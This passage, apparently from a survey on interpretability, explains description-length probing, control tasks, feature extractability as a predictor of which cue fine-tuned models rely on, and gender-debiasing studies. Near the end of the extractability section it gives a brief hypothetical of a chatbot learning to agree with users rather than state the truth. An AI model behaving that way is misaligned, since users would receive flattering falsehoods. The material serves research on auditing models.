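They conclude that description-length probes may be unnecessary for large datasets of this kind, though they don't mean this as a general criticism of the method. Filtering is simpler, but it left only about 1,600 of the 56,684 test items, and it did not always help. On a task of predicting whether two words have a grammatical link, a linear probe scored 64.5% with the trained BERT and 63.1% with the untrained one even after filtering. Filtering also requires knowing in advance what a probe might memorize, which is straightforward for words and tags but much less so for a tendency that shows up in long conversations.

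Ray Choudhury and Kalra also make a theoretical objection. For a simple probe with p weights and a large number n of labels, the cost of the probe is roughly

(p / 2) log₂ n

bits, whatever model the activations come from. If so, this part of the code length cannot distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. The published measurements suggest that the approximation does not apply here. The smallest probe Voita and Titov tried has about 53,000 weights, for which the formula gives around 530,000 bits. Its entire online code for the real tags at layer 1, labels included, took 90 kilobits. The formula assumes enough data to pin down every weight, and these probes are evidently far from that point.

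A different result does show that the code length from learning the probe is misleading by itself. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) measured online codes for the MiniBERTas, a set of models with the same design that Warstadt and others had earlier trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. It also measured a model trained on about 30 billion words and several untrained models. The total code length fell as the training text grew, mostly before 100 million words, but the part that comes from learning the probe was generally smallest for the untrained models.

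Zhang and colleagues explain that a probe can extract barely anything from an untrained model, so it learns very little, and learning adds few bits to the code length. In the extreme case, the probe guesses uniformly from beginning to end, so the labels take the full uniform code length and learning adds no bits. A low number of bits for learning can therefore mean either that the rule is simple or that the probe never found one. Distinguishing the two requires either the total code length or the remaining loss reported next to the bits for learning.

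### What a control task assumes

Selectivity is based on the assumption that the activations contain nothing about random tags, so success on them must come from the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where this assumption gave the wrong answer. Instead of using an external probe, they trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, to make the language model itself name the tag. They compared the prefix with ordinary probes on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values.

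On the reset model, the prefix got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% it would get by always predicting the most common tag. A probe with a hidden layer got 47.9%. The prefix therefore seemed to learn very little by itself. But on the trained model it got 74.5% of the random tags right, and its selectivity of 19.8 was the lowest of the three methods. The prefix thus ranked best at avoiding memorization on the first test and worst on the second.

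Li and colleagues resolved the conflict by also running the random tags on the reset model. Accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prefix, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the probe with a hidden layer, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe. Success on random tags therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, because a probe has to identify a word before it can assign the word's tag, and some activations make words easier to identify.

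Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers already relied on this fact, so the objection applies mainly to a stronger reading that treats selectivity as a measure of the probe alone. The effect can also go in either direction. An untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors made random tags easier to predict than ELMo's own layers did, whereas resetting the whole of GPT-2 made them harder to predict. A control task is safest for comparing two sets of labels on the same activations with the same probe. When the activations differ, a difference in selectivity may reflect the real labels, the control labels or both.

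### Controls for labels other than tags

The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers routinely report control-task baselines, along with results for several seeds and data splits and for all layers instead of only the best one. The right baseline depends on the label. Giving each word a random tag is a good control for parts of speech because the word is the obvious thing to memorize. For other labels, the researcher has to identify which incidental feature could reveal the label, then randomize the labels so that this feature still predicts them.

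Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for position in a chain of reasoning. They had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, write out step-by-step solutions to problems. They then copied the activations at one token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled the activations "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" otherwise, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations.

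They measured each probe by the probability that it scores a random recovering case above a random failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The averages over 25 tasks were 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But earlier work had found that activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far the reasoning had progressed.

The first control assigns one random label to all activations at the same position in the chain. This corresponds to assigning one random tag to each word, and a probe can solve it only by recognizing the position. Control probes scored 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. The second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes the link to particular questions. These control probes scored 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, so the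 typical success rate at each position explains only a small part of the original result. The one clear failure was Qwen on causal judgment questions, where the real probe scored 0.52, slightly below the first control.

The second control is more informative here because it measures how much a probe can gain from position when position is as predictive as it really is, while the first measures how well a probe can memorize arbitrary facts about positions. Both controls would work equally well with code length. A researcher would encode the shuffled labels with the same probe and the same blocks, then compare their total code length with that of the real labels. For preference labels, the incidental feature might be the wording of the options.

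All activations from one question also went into the same set, either training or test. Neighboring tokens in a chain have very similar activations, so a random split would have let the probe recognize questions it had already seen. Similarly, the online code needs all tokens from one conversation to be in the same block. Otherwise, the early blocks reveal labels in the later ones, and the code comes out too short.

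### Code length and the size of the trained probe

The regret of the online code is the extra code length due to learning the probe. In Voita and Titov's experiment, this regret was much larger for random tags than for real ones, and they took this to mean that random tags require a more complicated probe.

The theorem that Yang and colleagues proved in October 2026 supports this reading. If the probe fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its weights. The regret cannot exceed the total code length, which was 96 kilobits for the real tags at layer 1. The probe has about 2 million weights, which take up 66 million bits at the usual 32 bits per weight. If the probe fits its training tags closely enough, the theorem suggests that its weights have a description less than one hundredth of that size.

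The condition fails for the real tags at layer 0. "Run" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb, so no probe can fit both labels, however long it trains. The condition also fails for the untrained models that Zhang and colleagues probed. Those probes barely fit their labels, so a low regret there is not evidence of a simple rule.

Where the condition holds, a small regret guarantees that the trained probe has a short description. A probe with a short description can still have a large regret, because it may take many examples to find a rule that is simple to state. The 717 kilobits for random tags at layer 2 therefore do not prove that the probe for them is complicated. The pruned networks are better evidence that it is. At that layer, the probe for random tags kept 308 and 481 hidden units, compared with 75 and 41 for the real tags.

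## Predicting which cue a fine-tuned model will rely on

The researchers who probed ELMo only compared code lengths between labels and layers. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether a short code predicts anything about a model's behavior. They measured how easily a language model could learn each of two cues, fine-tuned the model on data in which both cues usually pointed to the right answer, and tested which cue it then relied on.

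They wanted to explain a 2019 result by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, who studied a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model concluded from "the lawyer followed the judge" that the judge followed the lawyer, apparently because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, word overlap gave the right answer in 90% of the cases where it occurred and the wrong one in 10%. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. The model therefore relied on word overlap even though its activations contained a better cue, which the training data favored.

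### Target features, spurious features and counterexamples

Lovering and colleagues reduced the problem to two features. The target feature always predicts the label. The spurious feature usually occurs with the target but has no reliable connection to the label. Training examples with both features are labeled 1, and those with neither are labeled 0, so a model can fit all of these examples perfectly using either feature.

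Only a third kind of example, which contains the spurious feature without the target, distinguishes the two rules. Its label is 0, so it is a counterexample to the spurious rule. The experimenters varied the share of counterexamples in the training data from 0% to 50%. They then tested each model on new counterexamples, which a model gets wrong if it relies on the spurious feature.

They measured how easily a model learns each feature with the online code of Voita and Titov, and defined

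relative extractability = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target),

where MDL, for minimum description length, is the length of the online code. A value above 1 means that the target is the easier feature to learn. To get the code length of the spurious feature, they trained classifiers to distinguish counterexamples from examples with neither feature. For the target, the classifiers had to distinguish examples with both features from counterexamples, since it is often hard to write natural sentences that contain only the target. Their hypothesis was that a model with a higher ratio would need fewer counterexamples before it adopted the target rule.

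### Sequences of numbers

In the first experiment, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. It had 200,000 training sequences. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, and the target was one of four features:

| Target feature | Code for spurious feature, kilobits | Code for target, kilobits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
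| It begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.0024 |
| Two neighboring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.0015 |
| The first number equals the last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.0009 |

The network made no errors when the target was the presence of a 1 and at least 0.1% of the training data, or 200 sequences, were counterexamples. But when the target was a match between the first and last numbers, it still relied on the wrong rule even when a large share of the training data were counterexamples.

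This result fits the hypothesis but is only a coarse test of it. One target was about as easy as its rival, and the other three took hundreds of times as many bits, so almost any measure of difficulty would have led to the same prediction.

### Twenty grammar datasets

In the second experiment, which covered a more useful range, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The target was one of three rules of English: agreement between subject and verb, the restriction of words like "ever" to contexts such as negation, and the gap that a question word leaves, as in "I know what you recognized." They paired these rules with spurious features such as sentence length, tense, or the presence of particular words.

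For example, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, and the noun just before the verb, "lawyer", is singular. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the singular noun in place. A model that has learned to accept sentences with a singular noun just before the verb will accept both versions.

Variations on these pairs gave 20 datasets, each starting from 2,000 training sentences. For every dataset and model, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect on the test sentences (F-score above 0.99). They calculated the rank correlation between this share and several measures of extractability. A negative correlation with the ratio means that models needed less counterevidence when the target was relatively easy to extract. T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are transformers, while the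 GloVe model is a recurrent network that reads fixed word vectors.

| Model | Ratio of code lengths | Spurious minus target | Spurious alone | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The ratio predicts better than either code length alone because the two features compete. BERT's code for the target took 299 bits in one dataset on gaps and 292 bits in one on words like "ever", so the two targets were about equally hard. But the spurious feature took 3,421 bits in the first dataset and only 15 in the second. A model is therefore much more likely to rely on the spurious feature in the second dataset, a difference that can't be predicted from the target's code length alone. When the ratio was high,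 models learned the target rule even without any counterexamples.

However, the ratio's advantage over the spurious feature's code length alone is small for every model except T5, and negligible for RoBERTa. This may be because the spurious features varied much more in difficulty than the target features. With BERT, the spurious features' codes ranged from 12 to 3,421 bits and the targets' from 93 to 443 bits, so most of the variation in the ratio came from the spurious feature.

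The sample of 20 datasets is also small, and the datasets are not fully independent because they share three grammatical rules. The GloVe result is harder to interpret than the others, since that model learned the target on its own in only 11 of the 20 datasets.

### What the classifiers measured

Lovering and colleagues let training change all of the language model's weights while they measured code length. Their numbers are therefore closer to a measure of how hard a feature is to learn through fine-tuning than of how hard it is to read from a fixed model's activations. The experiment shows only that when two features are available, a model tends to adopt the one it learns faster in isolation. This is less surprising than a prediction from fixed activations would be, and it doesn't establish that a probe on a frozen model would predict equally well.

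Some evidence suggests that readings from a frozen network are also informative. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained linear classifiers on the activations of untrained image networks. Color was easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. The trained networks represented color more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture, the same order as before training. However, the study measured decoding accuracy and did not test which feature determined the trained networks' answers.

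The choice of probe also affects how accurate such predictions are. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) used probe results to forecast how well models would do after fine-tuning. The most accurate probes did not always give the best forecasts, and forecasts based on 400 examples per class were generally worse than those based on 1,200.

A second problem is that some code lengths were longer than uniform guessing would give. Encoding 200,000 binary labels by uniform guessing takes 200 kilobits, but two targets in the number experiment took 242 and 398 kilobits. This happened because of a known weakness of the online code, which is that classifiers trained on the small early blocks make confident errors. The order of difficulty may still be right, since a feature that causes more such errors is harder to learn. But the size of the ratio depends partly on how badly a classifier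 overfits, so a ratio twice as large does not mean the target is twice as easy.

Lovering and colleagues repeated the analysis of the grammar datasets using the area under the validation loss curve instead of code length. The correlations with the ratio were −0.81 for T5, −0.72 for RoBERTa, −0.64 for BERT and −0.56 for GPT-2, but 0.02 for GloVe. The relationship therefore holds for all four transformers under both measures, but the order of the models changes, so it would be a mistake to conclude that code length works better for BERT than for T5.

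### The same bias in reinforcement learning

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and receives a score instead of a correct answer. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether relative extractability still predicts which cue a model uses under this kind of training. They had GPT-2 continue movie reviews. The model earned a high reward for writing positive text if the prompt contained the target feature, and for writing negative text if it did not. A separate sentiment classifier scored the text.

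In the hardest of the six tasks, the target feature was whether the first eleven tokens of the prompt contained an even number of spaces, the spurious feature was a hyphen at the beginning, and the ratio was 0.19. Swapping the two features in another task raised the ratio to 5.64. When training included no counterexamples, the model's average reward on prompts with only one of the two features rose with the ratio.

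Harder targets again required more counterexamples. The model needed 1% counterexamples to earn high reward on new ones in a task with a ratio of 0.65, 5% in a task with a ratio of 0.57, and 50% in the task of counting spaces. It needed none in the tasks with the easiest targets.

High reward on counterexamples did not always mean that the model had learned the target rule. In the space-counting task, a large share of counterexamples sharply lowered reward on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. Results were mixed on prompts that contained only the target, a type of prompt that never appeared in training. A tester who checked only the counterexamples would have missed both failures.

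The researchers discarded runs in which the model earned low reward on prompts with neither feature, so their results describe successful training. They also used only one pair of features at a time, and a measure of ease can fail when several cues compete. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a measure of how available a feature is to a network cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns after another one. It also finds that measured availability rises with the correlation between a shortcut and the true label, so the measure mixes how easy a cue is with how well it predicts the label.

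### Predicting the dataset size at which a network switches

Relative extractability ranks datasets, but it doesn't say how much evidence a model needs to overcome a given gap. The two-part code of Marty and colleagues gives an actual number. With L for the fixed bits of a rule and d for its extra bits per example, the target rule takes over once the number of examples exceeds

N* = (L(target) − L(spurious)) / (d(spurious) − d(target)).

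To test this formula, Marty and colleagues had to measure L for each rule separately. They shuffled all the features of their digit images except one, so that only that feature could predict the label. They trained networks on growing amounts of this data and added up the loss above its final value, as in the online code. They estimated d from the loss of each resulting network on images with the original mixture of features.

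Marty and colleagues then trained fresh networks on the original mixture, using datasets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The dataset size at which networks began to rely more on the other feature closely matched the prediction, with a correlation of 0.976 across their configurations. The networks shifted gradually, whereas the formula implies a sudden switch. They attribute this difference to networks that use part of each feature, which their theory doesn't cover.

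Collecting more data can give a model enough evidence to adopt a complicated but unwanted rule. In some experiments, the images carried small watermarks from a bank of patterns specific to their source. The watermarks helped to predict the label, but using them meant memorizing many patterns. Networks with a moderate amount of data relied on the shape of the digit. Networks with more data switched to the watermarks, which would be useless on images from a new source.

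The same reasoning can be applied to the grammar datasets. Let r be the share of counterexamples. Under the spurious rule, sentences without the spurious feature cost nothing to encode because their label is always 0. Sentences with it make up (1 + r)/2 of the data, and a fraction 2r/(1 + r) of them are counterexamples. The cost per sentence is therefore

d(spurious) = ((1 + r)/2) · H(2r/(1 + r)),

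where H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no label with probability p. The target rule makes no errors, so d(target) is zero. For 2,000 sentences, the target rule saves 21 bits when 0.1% are counterexamples, 142 bits at 1%, and 476 bits at 5%. A model should adopt the target when this saving exceeds the extra bits needed to describe it. In BERT's dataset with code lengths of 292 and 15 bits, the gap is 277 bits, so 1% would be too little and 5% would be enough.

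This is a rough calculation that neither group of researchers made, and it assumes that the measured code lengths approximate how long a description each rule needs. It suggests that the difference between code lengths should matter more than their ratio. In the grammar experiments, the difference had slightly stronger correlations than the ratio for T5, BERT and GPT-2, but with 20 datasets the gaps are too small to settle the question.

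The compression account also depends on the network training long enough to find the rule with the shortest code. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and simpler feedforward networks to decide whether a hidden subset of input bits contains an odd number of ones. With a fixed number of training steps, giving transformers more distinct examples could slow their learning so much that they ended with lower accuracy. Transformers coped better than feedforward networks with noisy labels but worse with complicated features, even when data were plentiful. A switching point measured for one architecture or training length may therefore be wrong for another.

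### Does extractability cause the choice?

Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown that a feature's extractability causes a fine-tuned model to rely on it. Some other property might make a feature both easy to extract and likely to be used. They suggest changing a feature's extractability through extra training and then repeating the fine-tuning.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, ran a related test on networks without pretraining. They generated data with two features and separately controlled how reliably each predicted the label and how strongly it appeared in the input. When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks with hidden layers relied more on the stronger one. If that feature was strong enough, they relied more on it even when it was less reliable. This bias was small in linear networks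 and increased with depth. When the features were the colors of two shapes in an image, enlarging one shape had the same effect. Ease of extraction therefore influences which cue a network learns, at least when experimenters vary it by changing the input.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied the activations by pretraining 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models trained on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between pairs of cities, using groups of cities entirely inside or entirely outside the Americas. On groups that mixed the two regions, the models' best accuracies ranged from 7% to 50%.

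They then trained two of the poor models to match the activations of one of the best, and kept the matching in place during fine-tuning. Afterward, the two models' accuracy on mixed groups was 28% and 27%. When a poor model was trained to match the good model's outputs instead, its accuracy stayed at about 7%. Much of the difference between the models therefore came from their activations, even though their outputs had been nearly the same before fine-tuning.

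The outcome was harder to predict than to change. A linear probe applied before fine-tuning placed only 7 of the 15 best models in its top tenth, though this is well above chance. Yang and Park could not identify which property of the activations made a model generalize well. A good measurement of extractability may therefore capture only part of what determines the result of fine-tuning.

### From cues to values and goals

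The features in these experiments are simple properties of an input, but a developer would want to know about broader tendencies, such as whether training a model to be more empathetic will also make it less honest. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) first represented each of 66 values by the difference between a model's activations for responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it. They then fine-tuned four models on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' choices in dilemmas involving the 66 values.

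The similarity between two values' activation vectors had a rank correlation of up to 0.45 with how much training on one affected the other. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05. A symmetric measure like this could have reached at most about 0.89. Activations therefore contain information about the effects of training that the descriptions lack, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues did not measure code lengths, so it is unknown whether those would predict the effects better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used similar readings from before training to forecast how narrow harmful training changes a model, with correlations of about 0.79.

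The order of training also affects which cue a model relies on. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross in a maze, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually influenced their choices more than color. Agents that learned two goals in turn kept some preference for features of the first. If the goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less. Earlier training may therefore make one of two equally easy-to-extract features more likely to become part of an agent's goal.

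A prediction made for one version of a model may also fail for a slightly later one. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the open language model OLMo3-32B, saved during pretraining. They gave it arithmetic problems whose example answers ran 1, 2, 3, so it could either continue the series or do the sum. It solved 81% of the problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Fine-tuning results also changed between neighboring versions. Nobody has shown that code lengths fluctuate in the same way, but it would be unwise to assume that extractability measured in one version predicts which cue the next will rely on.

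### Why the prediction does not apply to a finished model

Lovering and colleagues measured extractability before fine-tuning and used it to predict which rule a model would adopt. The same comparison can fail on a finished model, which may not follow the rule with the shorter code. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give a reason in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to report two features of the same input, the value of a single bit and whether four other bits had an odd sum.

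The networks learned to report both the easy and the hard feature perfectly on new inputs. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their activations, and a plot of the two main directions of variation showed almost nothing of the hard one. When a network was trained on the hard feature first, the gap was smaller but still there. Lampinen and colleagues measured variance instead of code length, but a feature that dominates the activations probably also has a short code. A short code in a finished model may therefore mean only that the feature is simple or that the model learned it early.

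Suppose an auditor finds it easier to read from a chatbot's activations whether an answer agrees with the user than whether the answer is true. If a developer trains the chatbot on examples where the true answer also agrees with the user, the experiments on fine-tuning suggest that the chatbot may learn to agree with users. To find out whether it already does, the auditor would need to test it on questions where the user is wrong.

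## Gender information in models trained to be less biased

Tests of a model's output are less informative once developers have trained the model to do well on them. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained language models on data edited to reduce gender bias, and some of the models' predictions became much less biased. They then used description-length probing to measure how easily a probe could still read gender from the activations, and checked whether the bias came back after a little more training.

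### Debiased data and biased predictions

The main task was to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. The dataset, Bias in Bios, contains nearly 400,000 biographies from the web, covers 28 occupations, and records each person as a man or a woman. Many occupations have an uneven gender split (women make up 15% of the software engineers), so a model can gain accuracy by using gender.

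Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has 120 million weights, together with a linear classification layer that turns its activations into a probability for each occupation. They used the original data and three altered versions. Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she", "husband" and "Mr". Subsampling discards biographies until each occupation has as many women as men, and oversampling reaches the same balance by repeating biographies of the less common gender. They trained ten models on each version, with different random seeds.

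To measure bias in the predictions, they compared the model's true-positive rates for women and men in each occupation. The true-positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the model classifies correctly. If a model recognizes 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 10 points. They added up the sizes of these gaps and calculated the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women. A correlation near 1 means the model does better on women in mostly female occupations and better on men in mostly male ones. The correlation can stay high even when the gaps are small.

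To measure gender information, they trained a linear probe on the activations that feed the classification layer and computed an online code. The test biographies included equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, so the uniform code takes exactly 1 bit per biography, and the probe cannot predict gender from occupation alone.

Finally, they froze RoBERTa and trained a new classification layer on the original, biased data. This layer has about 21,500 weights, less than 0.02% of the total. If debiasing had removed gender from the activations, the new layer should have had little gender information to use.

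### Occupation predictions before and after retraining

The table gives averages over the ten models. The average gap is the published sum divided by 28.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after | Average gap before, points | Average gap after, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
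| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

Subsampling was by far the best method when judged by predictions alone. It cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, and accuracy stayed at 86%. But compression barely changed, and the difference between 3.57 and 4.12 is well within the variation between seeds. Retraining the last layer brought the correlation back to 0.70. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing, because most of the improvement was in the classification layer and the activations still contained the information needed to undo it.

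Oversampling is a less dramatic case, but it perhaps shows the probe's value better. The oversampled model's original predictions were slightly less biased than the ordinary model's, so someone who compared only those would have chosen it. But its compression was twice as high, and a new classifier trained on its activations made the most biased predictions of all on both measures.

A further experiment confirms that the last layer can hide bias by itself. Orgad and colleagues froze the weights of a pretrained RoBERTa and trained only a classification layer. The correlation was 0.84 when they trained that layer on the original data and 0.16 when they trained it on subsampled data. The activations were identical in both cases, so the whole difference came from the last layer.

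### Pronouns and stereotyped occupations

The second task was coreference resolution with pronouns. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy", the pronoun refers to the physician and fits a stereotype. If "he" is changed to "she", the pronoun still refers to the physician but goes against the stereotype. A biased model does better on sentences that fit the stereotype, and the difference between its F-scores on the two kinds of sentence measures the bias.

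Orgad and colleagues debiased the training data by removing names, adding copies of sentences with male entities changed to female ones, or both. They then masked the pronoun and probed the activations at the occupation word for the gender associated with that occupation in US labor statistics. Because there are few occupations, a probe could easily memorize them, so they added occupations gradually to ensure that the probe always had to predict the gender of ones it had not yet seen.

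| Training data | Compression | F-score gap before retraining, points | F-score gap after, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Names removed | 2.07 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Gender-swapped copies added | 1.50 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Both changes | 1.54 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Training on gender-swapped copies reduced both compression and biased predictions, and much of the improvement remained after retraining. Across all the models, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the F-score gap. CEAT, the rival measure, tests whether activations for words about careers and families lie closer to those for male or female names. It accounted for 25% of the variation before retraining and almost none afterward, while compression still accounted for 71% after retraining. CEAT also failed to distinguish the ordinary occupation model from the debiased ones.

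The R² of 0.82 is based on four averages that form two clusters. Models with gender-swapped copies have lower compression and a smaller gap than models without them, and much of the correlation probably comes from this contrast. The correlation is good evidence that compression detects a successful intervention, but weaker evidence that it can rank models with similar amounts of bias.

### An untrained network scores higher than a fine-tuned one

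The compression of gender was 5.61 for a RoBERTa with random weights, 4.12 for the model fine-tuned on the original biographies, and 10.12 for the pretrained model. These values correspond to roughly 0.18, 0.24 and 0.10 bits per biography. Gender is therefore easier to read from the model with random weights than from the fine-tuned model, whose predictions are clearly biased.

As with ELMo, random layers still pass on traces of their input, and biographies are full of words like "he" and "she". Fine-tuning on occupations makes some of this gender information harder to extract. An untrained network has no tendency to associate women with nursing, so a compression of 5.61 cannot by itself be evidence of one.

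The baseline also differs between tasks. In the coreference experiment, compression was 0.83 for the untrained network, which is worse than uniform guessing, and 0.96 for the pretrained model. A compression of 1.98 is therefore high for coreference, while 1.70 was the lowest value for biographies. Compression also depends on dataset size, which is another reason not to compare absolute values from different studies.

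*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) calls a layer biased if its compression of gender exceeds that of the same layer in a randomly initialized model by more than some threshold. This comparison is a sensible correction for words that are easy to read from any network, but a poor definition of bias. In the occupation experiment, it would count the model trained on the original data as unbiased, even though that model's gaps matched the stereotypes most closely.

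The same problem appears in their own results. When they fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to predict occupations, compression often fell below the random baseline. They suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the classification layer, which is consistent with the experiment on frozen activations. A baseline shows how much of the compression is due to training, but whether the classification layer uses the information needs a separate test.

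### Why scrubbing left bias in the predictions

Scrubbing produced the lowest compression, but it only reduced the correlation between gaps and the share of women from 0.76 to 0.70. A developer who used compression to choose a model with fair predictions would have picked the scrubbed model over the subsampled one, whose correlation was 0.32.

The choice of bias measure explains part of this. Scrubbing reduced the average gap from 8.5 to 7.2 points, but the remaining gaps still followed the stereotypes. Another measure takes the women and men a model assigns to the same occupation and compares their true occupations. Scrubbing roughly halved the difference on that measure, from 9.5 to 4.9, but subsampling reduced it to 1.2.

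Scrubbing also leaves many indirect clues. A probe identified gender correctly in 68.8% of cases after scrubbing, compared with 90.7% for the original biographies. Orgad and colleagues found that "children" and "families" indicated women in scrubbed text, while "software" and "sports" indicated men. Even among nurses, "midwife" was associated with women and "emergency" with men. The occupations in the scrubbed training data were still unbalanced by gender, so a model could gain accuracy by using these words as stereotyped clues. Subsampling leaves every gendered word in place but removes the statistical link between gender and occupation.

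Compression measures how much gender information is easy to extract, but the training data determine whether using it helps the classifier. A small amount of gender information that the classifier uses can do more harm than a large amount it does not use.

### Debiasing can make a cue easier to extract

An earlier study, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021), found that compression rose as biased behavior fell. It examined biases that come from quirks of a dataset, including BERT's reliance on word overlap, a shortcut that McCoy and colleagues had found.

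They tested several methods that first train a weak model to capture the shortcut, then use its predictions to steer the main model away from it. One method multiplies the loss on each training example by

(1 − p)^γ,

where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label and γ controls the strength of the debiasing. With γ = 2, an example that the shortcut solves with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, while one that it solves with probability 0.2 gets a weight of 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails.

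The probe predicted whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. On MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, compression was 1.4 for an untrained BERT, 1.9 for a pretrained one, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 for the debiased models. Yet the debiased models relied less on the shortcut. On sentences designed to make the shortcut fail, their accuracy was between 53% and 75%, compared with 39% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model. Raising γ from 1 to 4 also raised compression.

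Mendelson and Belinkov repeated the comparison for seven combinations of dataset and cue. In six, models that resisted the cue better also tended to have higher compression, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. In the seventh, negation words on MNLI, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and there were exceptions within datasets too. On another collection of sentence pairs, two methods improved behavior but lowered the compression of word overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1.

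A plausible explanation is that a model needs to detect overlap to avoid being misled by it. Compression of broader linguistic properties, such as tense and subject number, differed little between ordinary and debiased models, so the increase seems specific to the cues the methods targeted.

Gender information can increase in the same way. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained BERT further with more dropout. Its scores on three tests of stereotyped output improved slightly, but the compression of gender in its final layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63. The only method that clearly reduced gender information in the activations was training a larger BERT from scratch on text with altered gender terms, which lowered compression from 23.08 to 11.98.

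### Removing gender from a retrieval model

These comparisons don't establish that gender information in the activations causes a particular bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*, tested this by removing the information. They studied retrieval models, which convert search queries and documents into vectors and rank each document by the dot product of its vector with the query's. They trained 25 models from versions of BERT with different random seeds, and excluded one that behaved abnormally.

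Retrieval training made gender easier to extract. Compression rose by between 9% and 47%, depending on the seed. Gender remained much easier to extract than occupation, so by the reasoning of Lovering and colleagues, a model might use gender as a shortcut for occupation.

The researchers tested the models on real search questions. Some required gender information, such as one about Finland's first female prime minister, and others were about people but didn't specify their gender. The models performed differently on questions about women than on questions about men. If the gender information in the vectors caused this gap, removing it should have narrowed the gap.

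To remove it, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict gender, then projected the vectors onto the directions that the classifier does not use. With W for this projection and f for the model, the score of document d for query q becomes

s(d, q) = W f(q) · W f(d).

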